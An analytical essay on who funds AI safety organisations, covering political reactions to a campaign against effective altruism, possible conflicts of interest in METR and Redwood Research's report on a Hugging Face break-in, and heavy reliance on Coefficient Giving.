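Some legislators became more interested in meeting AI safety advocates. Nate Soares of MIRI went to Washington to see one member of the House, and about six others came with questions. Mowshowitz notes that the interest came especially, but not only, from Democrats. The campaign was aimed at Trump's supporters, so any damage would appear mainly among Republicans.

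The evidence there is thin but less encouraging. Humans First gave up its bipartisan structure after the first wave of criticism. White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because they thought Amodei "a little too weird" for the president, but that was months before the memo. The November elections don't settle the question, because a national swing against Republicans would hide any effect of the campaign. The new Congress also hasn't voted on AI yet. A better test would compare how often Republican offices agreed to meet AI safety groups before and after September, and check whether groups funded by Coefficient Giving lost more meetings than others.

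Effective altruism itself seems to have survived well so far. Robinson, who represents the movement and so has a reason to be upbeat, told AFP that it was growing again and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October. But AFP reports that Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud in 2022 had badly damaged the movement for several years, so its reputation can suffer when an accusation is serious and true.

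### Who pays the investigators?

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and the two organisations published a 91-page report in August. If their funders' interests had influenced the report, the public's best account of a serious accident would be unreliable.

Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The Stanford Review lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Bankman-Fried's defunct FTX Future Fund among Redwood's other large donors. METR relies mostly on foundations and individuals and refuses company money, though it uses AI companies' models for free.

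Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR for its chief executive's past support for open borders and for its work with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Neither point is relevant to whether METR described the break-in accurately.

The donors' investments are more relevant. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, though he has promised to give any returns to philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led that $124 million round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares such arrangements to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the company's drug. Its main example is SaferAI, which rates AI companies and gets most of its money from Tallinn. The article accepts that SaferAI has issued critical ratings, but argues that a conflict of interest needs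 to be disclosed whatever the results.

The conflict could bias a report on OpenAI in either direction. An investor in Anthropic might gain if the report embarrassed a competitor, but lose if it led to limits on every AI company. The investigators couldn't have invented the main event, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI could also have contradicted any false details.

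OpenAI had more opportunity than any donor to influence the findings, because it controlled the systems and records that the investigators needed. In the experiment with economics papers, trust fell by about half when the supplier of the data could review the results. The terms on which OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access therefore probably matter more than their donor lists. A second investigation of the same records by a team with different funders would be an even better safeguard.

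The conflict could soon grow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' market value. METR bans gifts from the leading companies' employees, so it could not take this money directly. The ban would be harder to apply if employees gave to a foundation that then funded METR.

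### Relying on one donor

The gifts with amounts listed on Epoch AI's list of funders total $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or about 96%. This percentage overstates Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's income, because the list omits small gifts and the value of company contracts.

| Organisation | What is public about Coefficient Giving's support |
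|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 96% of listed gifts |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Almost all its funding as of 2023, including grants of $55 million and $42 million |
| Redwood Research | A $36 million grant |
| Center for AI Safety | More than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 |
| Transformer | Its primary funder |

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that few other donors offered grants this large when these groups were starting. They also spare researchers a lot of fundraising. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, told Politico it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the organisation funded many AI policy groups that didn't particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

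But a funder can have influence without interfering. A director who depends on one foundation for 96% of the organisation's gifts will think carefully before criticising it, and outsiders can't tell when that has happened. If the foundation misjudges an approach, many groups may repeat the mistake. An opponent who discredits Moskovitz can use the same argument against all of them.

Finding other donors would help only if their wealth doesn't rise and fall together. Suppose a group has a $10 million budget, with 95% of it from one foundation. If the foundation halves its support, the group loses $4.75 million. If the group instead had five equal donors and one halved its support, it would lose only $1 million. But if all five hold their wealth in AI shares and a crash makes them all halve their gifts, the group loses $5 million.

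Company funding has its own problems. Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and it later had to apologise to its own mathematicians because of that agreement.
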